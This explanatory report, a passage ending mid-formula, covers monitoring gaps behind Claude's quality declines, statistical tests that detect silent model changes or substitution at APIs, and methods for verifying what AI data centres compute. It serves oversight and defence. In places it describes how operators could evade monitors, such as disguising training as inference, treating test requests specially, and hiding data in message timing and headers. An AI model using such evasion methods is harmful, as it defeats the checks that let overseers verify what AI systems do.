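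The deletions also prevented the server from reusing work it had stored from earlier requests. Anthropic believes this explains why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. A customer could notice the faster usage without judging any answers, but harder tasks would also use up an allowance faster. The fault got through human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

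The third change was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had found no decline in quality. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from its instructions one at a time and ran a wider range of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it, probably because the investigation was already under way.

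Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but published its full explanation seven weeks after the first change. Many of its staff were using test versions of Claude Code instead of the public one. It has since promised to have more staff use the public version and to test every change to the instructions more broadly. The continuous evaluations it planned in 2025 may have helped it quickly rule out the model servers as the cause, but evaluations of the servers alone could not detect a fault in Claude Code.

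### The gaps in monitoring function

In Rao and colleagues' terms, both declines were failures of function, and operational monitoring had little to detect. The difficulties reported for operational monitoring include logs scattered across many machines and costs beyond computing, such as human labour. Those reported for monitoring function include a lack of tools for comparing models systematically, the difficulty of detecting gradual decline and tracking performance over long periods, and a shortage of reliable correct answers to compare a model's output with. These findings come from three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers, so they describe what practitioners find difficult and don't show how often monitoring fails.

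The shortage of correct answers is the hardest of these to overcome, because someone has to determine what the right answer was, often after a delay and at some expense. Operators may therefore measure something easier, such as whether answers are coherent or consistent. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that such measures can miss a severe loss of accuracy. In conversations of 100 turns, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty. Over the same period, its stability score rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and its coherence score fell only from 0.54 to 0.47.

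Failures that monitoring misses also appear in public records. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 36 verifiable incidents and found that 53% were silent, meaning people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The figure is a rough guide at best, because it covers only incidents that became public and the classification counts some kinds of failure as silent by definition.

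Bajaj also distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from those that a suitable monitor would have caught. The stray Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's answers were of the second kind. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters, but it would not have detected the deleted reasoning in Claude Code.

### How far to trust complaints

In both 2025 and 2026, users were right that Claude had become worse. But these cases are not a fair sample of complaints, because a company has little reason to publish a post-mortem when it finds no fault. Willison considered the 2025 case notable because such complaints often prove unfounded.

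Microsoft's data are more favourable. Chen and colleagues found that 6.6% of AI incidents reported by people were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of those reported by monitors. However, these reports had already entered the company's incident system, and some came from its own engineers, so the false-alarm rate for social media posts is probably much higher. Human reports were somewhat harder to act on. Teams passed 14.3% of them to another team, compared with about 9% of monitors' reports, which often name the failing service.

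The number of complaints is also a poor measure of how many answers are bad. One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops warned that people tend to ignore automatic surveys unless they are unhappy.

Users are less reliable about causes than about symptoms. In 2025, according to The Decoder, some suspected that Anthropic was restricting Claude's performance or had secretly changed the model. Anthropic replied that it never lowers quality because of demand. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that many users suspected a shortage of computing power in 2026. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure but blamed the decline on the three changes. The suspicion was understandable, since one of those changes reduced how much the model reasoned, which saves computing power. It also saves users time,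 so the change alone does not show why Anthropic made it.

Some users tried to measure the decline. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Laurenzo found that Claude had begun to edit code before researching it and that its reasoning had become shallower.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team responded on Hacker News to an analysis estimating that reasoning had fallen about 67% by late February. A change that month had hidden the reasoning from users and saved transcripts without reducing it, and Cherny thought this had probably affected the analysis. Cherny also cited two changes that could have reduced the reasoning itself, but one of them, the lower default setting, did not come until March. Laurenzo's finding about editing is stronger evidence because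 the order in which Claude reads and edits files does not depend on whether its reasoning is visible.

Other outside figures are harder to interpret. Nolan cites the security company TrustedSec, which measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Anthropic's 3% came from one evaluation of one change, so the two are not comparable. Nolan also cites tests by Veracode in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These figures compare different models and are almost equal, so they are not evidence that Claude Code declined in March.

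Specific reports helped most. Anthropic credits people who submitted feedback through Claude Code or posted examples that others could reproduce. A Thai word in an English answer suggests a fault in how the server chooses tokens, while a complaint that Claude seems less intelligent could fit almost any of the six causes.

Complaints also depend on someone reading the answers. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious in a conversation, but in an automated process it may not show until three tasks later. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an agent system whose 4,286 tests and 827 other checks passed during most of its silent failures. A person who spent 30 minutes a week looking at the product as a user found more of these failures than the automated checks did. The operators also had a language model review each day's output. The review found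 real faults, including a fabrication, but it had two bugs, one of which caused false reports that text had been cut off.

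## Testing from outside whether an API still serves the same model

Customers who suspect that a provider has changed its model, as some Claude users did in 2025, can send the same prompts repeatedly and check whether the answers still follow the same pattern. Response times and traffic patterns are weak evidence because they also depend on the server's load and software, and a replacement model of similar size may answer just as fast.

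A model's name is not enough to establish that an API still serves the same model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that serve their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered names, but only five documented a name that refers to one fixed version, and only two published a list of the versions their general names currently referred to. The name "deepseek-chat" has worked since May 2024, but DeepSeek has changed the version it refers to several times.

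Companies that serve other developers' models have an additional motive to change a model quietly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies model substitution, in which a provider serves a different model from the one it advertises. The substitute may be a smaller model or a quantised one, whose weights the provider stores at lower precision to save memory. A provider may also redirect requests to another model when the advertised one is overloaded. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of three unofficial resellers, found evidence consistent with false claims about which model was being served at some of their API endpoints, the network addresses at which a provider serves a model.

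### Comparing two samples of answers

One unusual answer doesn't prove that an API has switched models, because a server picks tokens partly at random. Turning off this randomness doesn't solve the problem. Cai and colleagues turned it off for two small models and sent 100 questions to commercial APIs, but the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models.

The customer needs a statistical test that compares a sample of the API's current answers with a reference sample, which can come from the same API last month or from a trusted copy of the model. The test raises an alarm if the difference between the two samples would be very unlikely had both come from the same probability distribution. The customer sets the false-alarm rate, often at 5%. The test's power, or recall, is how often it detects a real difference.

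Suppose a prompt asks for a colour, and the model says "blue" with probability p before a change and q afterwards. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the number of answers needed in each sample is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

Detecting a shift from 50% to 60% takes about 385 answers per sample, and detecting a shift from 50% to 51% takes about 39,000. Because small changes require so many answers, researchers have looked for ways to get more evidence from each one.

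Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used whole passages of text. They asked a model to continue 25 extracts from Wikipedia, collected an average of 10 continuations of each, and measured the similarity of two continuations by the number of positions at which they had the same token. If the model hasn't changed, an old and a new continuation should be as similar, on average, as two old ones or two new ones. The test statistic is

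similarity within the old sample + similarity within the new sample − 2 × similarity between the samples.

The tester can use a permutation test to find out how large this number gets by chance. This means shuffling the answers between the two samples many times and recalculating the number each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the test flags a change.

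In simulations, the test's median power against quantised and watermarked models was 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. If all 31 had served those weights, one or two would have failed by chance at a 5% false-alarm rate.

Cai and colleagues got weaker results with the same kind of test. It detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. For a larger model, it raised alarms no more often than chance when the provider used a quantised version for 20% of requests. Classifiers they trained to distinguish a quantised model's text from the original's were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Classifiers of the same type had earlier told different models apart with about 98% accuracy.

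### Log-probability tracking

Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest token probabilities, usually 5 to 20 of them, along with the chosen token. These give much more information than the token alone, which shows only the result of one random draw. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" as a prompt and ask for one token in reply. The prompt doesn't need to be tailored to a particular change, because fine-tuning (further training on new examples) and quantisation usually alter all of a model's weights and so affect its answers to almost any prompt. Prompts of up to 33 tokens worked only slightly better.

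The returned values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, because the result of a calculation depends slightly on the other requests in the batch and on which graphics processor handles it. The method therefore compares averages. If aᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the first sample, bᵢ is its average in the second, and m tokens appear in total, the statistic is

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₘ − bₘ|) / m.

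A permutation test then determines whether S is larger than chance would explain.

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change the method can detect. It contains 58 altered versions of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Some versions were fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with each step using a single conversation. Others had a fraction of their weights removed or random noise added to their weights. Each test compared 10 samples per prompt from the original with 10 from the altered version.

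The score in the table is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the test statistic is higher for a randomly chosen changed model than for a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one request per prompt every hour.

| Method | What it compares | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
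| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text of answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the overall scores alone don't show that log probabilities are more accurate than algebra questions. The difference in cost is not in doubt, and the advantage in accuracy was clearer for small changes. Log-probability tracking still had an AUC of at least 0.9 when 1 weight in 1,024 was removed. The algebra test reached that level only when 1 in 16 was removed, and model equality testing only when half were. Log-probability tracking also detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods did poorly at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices.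 In one model, a LoRA step changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as an ordinary step did.

Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months, comparing each group of 24 consecutive responses with the next. Repeated testing needs a stricter threshold than a single test, because an hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year on a model that never changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of monitoring as change-point detection, in which reducing false alarms generally delays the detection of real changes. Chauvin's team reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so they probably missed many smaller changes.

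The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Open models accounted for 34 of the changes, but open models probably also made up most of the sample, since OpenAI and xAI together supplied only 33 endpoints. The researchers had no record of true changes to check the results against. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not answer, and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

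The method's main limitation is access to log probabilities. Of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, only 164 (23%) returned them. Providers can also raise the cost of short tests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, but not through its own API.

### Prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied

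In February 2026, some of the same researchers published a method that needs only the text of the answers. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens are almost equally likely to begin the answer. At a low temperature, a tiny change in the model can make one of these tokens much more likely than the others.

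The model gives each possible token a score, and the server converts the scores into probabilities. If only two tokens have a realistic chance, and the first token's score is higher by a gap of δ, the first token's probability at temperature T is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−δ/T)).

With an exact tie, δ is 0 and p is 50% at every temperature. Suppose a small update changes δ to 0.02. At a temperature of 1, p becomes 50.5%, and by the earlier formula a customer would need about 157,000 answers per sample to notice the change. At a temperature of 0.01, δ/T is 2, so p becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%, and about 20 answers per sample are enough.

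A low temperature helps only near a tie. If the gap was 1 before the update and 1.02 afterwards, the first token wins practically every time at a temperature of 0.01, and the answers don't change at all. Statisticians measure how much one answer reveals about δ by its Fisher information, which in this two-token case is

p(1 − p) / T².

At a tie, this equals 1/(4T²), which grows without limit as T approaches 0. Away from a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly as exp(−δ/T), which is faster than T² shrinks, so the information falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove that the information behaves the same way in both cases with a full vocabulary, for almost every direction in which the weights could change.

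Exact ties are common, although they should almost never happen if scores can take any value. The researchers attribute them to rounding and to the same small fluctuations that affect log probabilities. They look for ties by sending very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping any prompt that gets more than one answer. An evenly tied prompt passes this check three times out of four. With 1,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input at 95 of 131 commercial endpoints (73%). With 2,000 prompts, and an allowance for models that must reason before they answer, the number rose to 102 (78%).

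The simplest way to use a border input is to record 50 answers as a reference, collect a few more later, and raise an alarm if either set contains a token that the other lacks. This rule almost always detects when a tie has collapsed into a single token, but it raises too many false alarms when the second set is small. For example, three answers to an evenly tied prompt are all the same a quarter of the time, even if the model hasn't changed. In their experiments, the researchers instead measured how much each token's share had changed and averaged the result over five prompts, with three new answers to each.

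In their test on a nine-model version of TinyChange, the method had an AUC of 0.9, and 0.87 for detecting a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, about 15 times as much as log-probability tracking, because the method takes 15 requests an hour instead of one. The best alternative that used only text, model equality testing at temperature 0, had an AUC of 0.61 at the same price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

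The researchers also checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight of them. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study, though the two studies used different endpoints and different criteria for a change. One of the eight changes has good outside confirmation in the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion on 29 January 2026. Customers who had not read the changelog would have kept requesting the old model by name and receiving answers from the new one.

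### Allowing for honest differences between providers

Log-probability tracking and border inputs compare an endpoint with its own past, so they can't detect a provider that has served a substitute from the start. Detecting that requires a reference from elsewhere, but an honest provider's outputs can also differ from the reference. Honest providers run the same model with different default temperatures, penalties for repeated words and hidden instructions, often without documenting them. A test that requires an exact match to one distribution may flag many of these providers, and a threshold loose enough to pass them all may miss real substitution.

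*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) starts from the fact that an unusual setting shifts all the answers in a batch a little, while a provider that sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model leaves 90% of the answers unchanged and makes some of the rest look very odd.

The tester needs a copy of the advertised model and uses it to measure how surprising each answer is. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. For each answer, the score is

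z = (total surprise − expected total surprise) / standard deviation.

If an answer's total surprise is 80, and the model's own answers would average 50 at those positions with a standard deviation of 8, then z is (80 − 50) / 8 = 3.75.

The tester doesn't know the provider's settings, so the program tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one at which the scores of the whole batch add up to nearly zero. This removes most of any shift that affects every answer. The program then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a limit. To set the limit, the researchers generated batches of answers from the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, they found the count that these batches exceeded at most 5% of the time, then used the highest of these counts. For batches of 200 answers, the limit was between 5 and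 8.

They tested the method on 26 endpoints that they classed as honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B-it. They used short answers with fixed settings, and also longer answers with each provider's default settings. The false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. To measure power, they mixed real answers from other models into answers from the advertised one. The table shows how often the test detected 10% substitution in a batch of 200:

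| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
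| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The test detected models from other families almost every time. It was worst at detecting the previous release of the advertised model, which writes in a similar way. At 10% substitution, about 20 of the 200 answers in a batch come from the substitute, and for Qwen's short answers, at least eight of the 200 had to look odd before the test raised an alarm. Doubling the batch to 400 raised the detection rate from 33% to 62%. A larger batch did not help with long answers from the previous release on its developer's platform, where the test detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from the substitute.

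These are strong results for a difficult problem. When they had to tolerate the same range of honest settings, adapted versions of model equality testing and of the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) had no power to detect 10% substitution by the previous Qwen release or the smaller Gemma. However, the researchers had no independent proof that the 26 endpoints were honest and relied on the providers' documentation and a short check that each endpoint obeyed the temperature setting.

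The results also depend on which settings count as legitimate. When the researchers stopped counting repetition penalties as legitimate, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short answers. They analysed ten more endpoints separately because these used 4-bit weights, added instructions or ignored the temperature setting. One openly adds its own instructions to every request, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. But the test almost never flagged the three Qwen endpoints with 4-bit weights, so a customer who regards heavy quantisation as a kind of substitution would rarely be warned.

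An audit of 200 requests costs less than $0.16, not counting two to eight minutes of graphics processor time. But it requires the advertised model's weights, so nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI could use it to check a reseller of Claude or GPT-6.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for such closed models. It asks five simple questions, such as a request to choose a number, 50 times each, and compares the answers with 5,000 collected from a trusted source, usually the developer's own API. Models differ in the answers they give most often, and for four advertised models the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time about whether the endpoint served that model or one of 15 others. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. These figures are for complete substitution, which is much easier to detect than the 10% substitution in the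 API-TAIL tests. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same two-sample comparison to agents, using the tools they choose.

### What an alarm means

An alarm from any of these tests is evidence that the answers follow a different distribution, but it doesn't identify the cause. The cause could be fine-tuning, quantisation, a different system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model), new software or a move to other graphics processors. In one case that log-probability tracking found, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens into text.

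Miao and colleagues can also name the most likely substitute, but only from a list of models whose answers they have already recorded. If the real substitute isn't on the list, the method may pick the nearest match. Their test also flagged a change when the provider had changed a setting but not the model.

An alarm also doesn't indicate whether the service has become worse. Cai and colleagues ran several benchmarks on models in their original form and in an 8-bit version. On a mathematics test, Llama-3-70B solved 35.6% of the problems in both forms, while Llama-3-8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2% in the 8-bit version. Customers have to measure quality separately, on the tasks that matter to them.

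Safety needs separate testing, since a single-letter prompt can't reveal whether a model still refuses dangerous requests. The developer's published safety tests may not help, because none of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined published enough for an outsider to link an API's answer to the evaluation of the version that produced it. Six of the nine also had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or competitive use in ways that could discourage independent testing. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for benchmarking in the public interest, and rules on when a company must disclose a change or repeat its evaluations.

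The absence of an alarm is also limited evidence that nothing has changed. As with Claude Code in 2026, the change may be in software that a test of the API doesn't reach. On three occasions in 2025, users of Grok on the social network X received a version with an altered system prompt, which a test of xAI's API might have missed. A test can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, as one of Claude's did at first, a test that sends one request an hour has an 82% chance of missing it over a day. A test that looks only at the first token can't detect that a provider has merely made its answers shorter.

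### Providers that treat test requests differently

All these tests assume the provider handles the tester's requests like anyone else's. A dishonest provider that recognised a test could answer it with the advertised model and send other customers' requests to a cheaper one. A pass therefore applies only to the requests the tester sent. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that, for the same reason, their estimate of the share of traffic a substitute handles may not hold for ordinary users.

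Some tests are easier than others for a provider to detect and treat specially. Log-probability tracking, border inputs and the five simple questions all repeat a few unusual prompts many times, which ordinary customers seldom do. API-TAIL is less conspicuous because it sends realistic requests, such as conversations, coding tasks and mathematics problems, and needs only one answer to each. Chauvin and colleagues point out that special treatment is also risky for the provider, because it could create inconsistencies that other tests would find, and exposure would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

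Cai and colleagues conclude that no test based on software alone can reliably catch a determined provider. They suggest a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can prove which program and weights it is running. In their trial with a small Llama model, this reduced tokens generated per second by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with one. The customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider, but the provider still has to agree to install the system and publish the proofs.

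## Recording what enters and leaves an AI data centre

Governments may want to know what a cluster of AI chips is doing. For example, if rival countries agreed to keep running their existing models but limit the training of more powerful ones, each would want to check the other's data centres without revealing its own model weights, research or customer data. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). A rival country would have little reason to trust such reports unless it could check them.

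The inspector's first task would be to tell training from inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests.

### Traffic inside the cluster and at its boundary

Training produces a regular pattern of network traffic. In each step, the chips process a batch of examples, calculate how the weights should change, and exchange the results, called gradients, before the next step begins. Chips that serve users need less coordination, because one user's request doesn't depend on another's.

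*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used this pattern to identify training jobs on a cloud platform whose operator could not see how customers had set them up. The program read one minute of flow records from the switches of a cluster with 2,880 graphics processors. It assigned two processors to the same job if they exchanged data, then merged groups that occupied the same machines, because traffic within a machine never reaches a switch. It found 19 training jobs, which the researchers confirmed with the customers.

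The program could also identify how a job divided its work. Processors that hold different layers of a model send each other messages of constant size, while processors that hold copies of the same layers exchange gradients in messages of varying sizes at the end of each step. In five jobs with 1,024 processors each, the program classified every communicating pair correctly. In another job of that size, it reconstructed the timing of the training steps to within 0.3%. But nobody was trying to hide anything, and Jiang and colleagues do not report testing the program on inference. Their rule for finding jobs would also group machines that jointly serve one large model.

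Oyaniyi, Mallik and colleagues compared learning and inference on a much smaller scale in *Fingerprinting AI Applications and Phases in Edge-Assisted Distributed Learning and Inference*. Two small Nvidia computers trained models on their own data and sent the updated weights to a third, an arrangement called federated learning. A classifier used the volume, speed and delay of the traffic to separate learning from inference with 100% accuracy. It also distinguished four phases of learning (downloading the model, training it, uploading it and evaluating it) with 95.9% accuracy, and most of its errors came from confusing downloading with evaluation.

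The perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears, because the computers trained an image classifier and a model of human movement but used a third model, which detects objects in pictures, for inference. The traffic classifier may have recognised the program instead of the activity. Oyaniyi and colleagues argue that learning and inference naturally behave differently on a network. This is plausible, but confirming it would take a test with the same model in both roles.

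Both experiments recorded the exchange of gradients or weights. When a single data centre trains a model, that exchange stays inside the building. An observer at the boundary may see training data arrive and little else until someone copies the finished weights out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers network taps, devices that copy passing traffic, at several distances from the chips. Taps on individual chips' connections would be very difficult to install, while taps on servers or racks would be easier but reveal less.

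### Telling training from inference by power draw

Electricity has to enter a data centre even when no gradients enter or leave it. Chips draw more power while they calculate than while they exchange gradients, and in a large training run they switch between the two in unison, about once a second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, during which power use across the data centre fluctuated by tens of megawatts.

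In 2026 researchers tried to detect training at several distances from the chip. Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters built into graphics processors, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. This costs little, but the operator's software reports the readings, so the method needs chips that prevent tampering. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe clamped around the supply cables of one processor. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe but compared the current with a baseline for the work the operator had declared. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied a meter serving a whole facility, but had to simulate the data.

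| Study | Measurement | Main result | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters on the chip | 98.2% accuracy | About 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one processor | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Current, compared with declared work | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | Same |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility meter | At least 96% of training runs detected | 27% of five-minute windows, 87% of runs within a day |

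The hardest disguise to detect in the first two studies was LoRA fine-tuning mixed with inference, with a long stretch of ordinary answering after each brief update to the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp use an extra rule to look for the short dip in power during the update. Kimpson did not test this disguise. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. In the facility simulation, varying the amount of work in each step hid training most effectively. This did not slow training, but in a small-scale experiment the model needed 93% more computation to reach the same result.

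A facility meter would have to take a reading at least twice a second, because averaging over a full second would smooth away most of the pattern. False alarms would add up, as they do with repeated API tests. A rate of 1% per five-minute window would produce about three a day, so Kimpson and colleagues combined a day's windows into one test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. These rates assume that real inference resembles their simulation. They acknowledge that innocent work with a regular rhythm, such as processing a large batch of documents, could also set off the detector, and that an operator could flatten the pattern with energy storage between the chips and the meter.

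Kimpson's comparison with declared work needs no examples of hidden training. It detected all 188 training episodes hidden among inference and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, most of which was idle time. However, these results come from one processor running a very small model. The operator also controls the chip while the inspector records the baseline. When training supplied just 18 of the 358 windows used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed the best-hidden training run completely. It still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so testing it on undisguised training would not have exposed the problem. Even a correct alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, because an undeclared scientific calculation would also trigger one.

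Power is a poorer guide to the amount of hidden work. The operator controls the chip's voltage, the format of the numbers and their values, all of which affect the energy used per operation. Using measurements on Nvidia's A100 processors, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that a power record alone could leave room for hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the one the operator declared. This is a worst-case bound, but a schedule designed to use the expected amount of energy could hide work equal to at least 0.41 times capacity. The worst-case bound falls to 0.059 if the inspector can rerun the declared work and the operator accepts further restrictions.

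### What a volume limit can exclude

Another option is to limit how much data may leave the data centre, which is attractive because answers are small and models are large. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) estimates that OpenAI's format for streaming answers adds about 200 bytes of packaging to each token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 200 kB. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes 1 TB, as much as about five million such answers.

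At a small site this difference is easy to use. A service that sends 10,000 answers a day sends 2 GB, so a 1 TB model would equal 500 days of normal traffic. The difference is harder to use at a large site. Cankaya and colleagues consider a data centre with 100,000 graphics processors, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. It would send 40 GB a second, and a limit that allowed this traffic would also allow the whole model to leave in 25 seconds.

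Removing the packaging could allow a limit about 90 times lower, because with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, a program can encode each token in 18 bits, a little over 2 bytes. Even then, someone could still copy the model out in less than 40 minutes. To keep 1 TB from leaving within a year, the limit would have to be about 32 kB a second. With the packaging, that is enough for roughly 160 tokens a second, less than a tenth of what one of the 100,000 processors produces.

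Volume limits may be more useful against training that is spread over several sites. Scher and Thiergart note that sites training one model together have to exchange gradients, while sites that only answer requests don't need to be closely linked. If two sites must each send 1 TB of gradients every 10 seconds, each needs 100 GB a second, well above the 40 GB a second that the large data centre needs for its answers. But if they can train almost as well by exchanging updates once an hour, each needs only about 0.3 GB a second, which would not stand out from normal traffic. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training may make the approach ineffective.

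No limit on data volume can rule out training within one site, because the finished weights need to leave at most once, and not at all if the same site serves the model. Some valuable results are also tiny, such as the text of a scientific discovery, which could fit into a single answer.

### A sealed record of the traffic

Cankaya and colleagues propose recording the data that enter and leave an AI data centre without showing the inspector their content. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the design in April 2026. It uses hashes, which are short fingerprints of data, here 32 bytes long. The same data always produce the same hash, changed data produce a different one, and nobody can calculate the data from the hash. Once the inspector holds the hash, the operator can't change the data without the inspector noticing.

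A gateway device on each of the data centre's outside links would intercept messages just inside the point where it decrypts them. The device would compute a hash for each group of messages and send only the hashes to the inspector, who would record when each hash arrived. The operator would keep the original messages.

Later, the inspector would choose some of the hashes, and the operator would have to send the matching prompts and answers to a secure checking facility. The facility would rerun the model on the prompts and hash the resulting messages. A match would show that the cluster had done the work the operator declared. The facility would need white-box access to run the model, but the inspector would not see the weights or messages directly.

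Suppose each hash covers 150 messages of one token each, and two prompts produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the operator must keep an index of where each answer falls. Larger groups of messages need fewer hashes but more computation for each check. Very small groups are risky for the operator, because if a hash covered a single token, the inspector could hash all 200,000 possible tokens in advance and look up which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least 10 tokens in each message or covering about 100 messages with each hash.

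Hashing the content is not enough, because a sender can also hide information in the size and timing of messages and in the headers that direct them across a network. If a sender opens 1,000 connections a second and chooses between two port numbers for each, the choices alone carry about 10 MB a day. The gateway would therefore overwrite the header fields that a sender can choose freely and release all messages on a fixed schedule.

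Some of those fields must stay unpredictable to prevent attackers from taking over connections. The operator and the inspector would jointly produce random numbers for the gateway to put in them, each committing to a number before seeing the other's. Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, would give both sides a copy of the device's output. Each side could then check the other's equipment without trusting it.

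### Storage, spot checks and imperfect replay

Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much storage a year of records would need at the large data centre described above if every token were hashed separately. A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 TB.

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Outgoing data | 40 GB a second |
| Hashes, kept by the inspector | 200 PB |
| Original messages, kept by the operator | 1,260 PB |
| Hard drives for the original messages | About €22.5 million |

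They estimate that the drives would cost less than 1% as much as the data centre. This covers one copy of the data on bare drives and excludes servers, electricity and backups, but it assumes deliberately pessimistic data volumes. Storing one hash per 100 messages would reduce the inspector's share of the data to 2 PB, and compression would reduce the operator's share.

The inspector would not have to check everything. If a share p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one false record is

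1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

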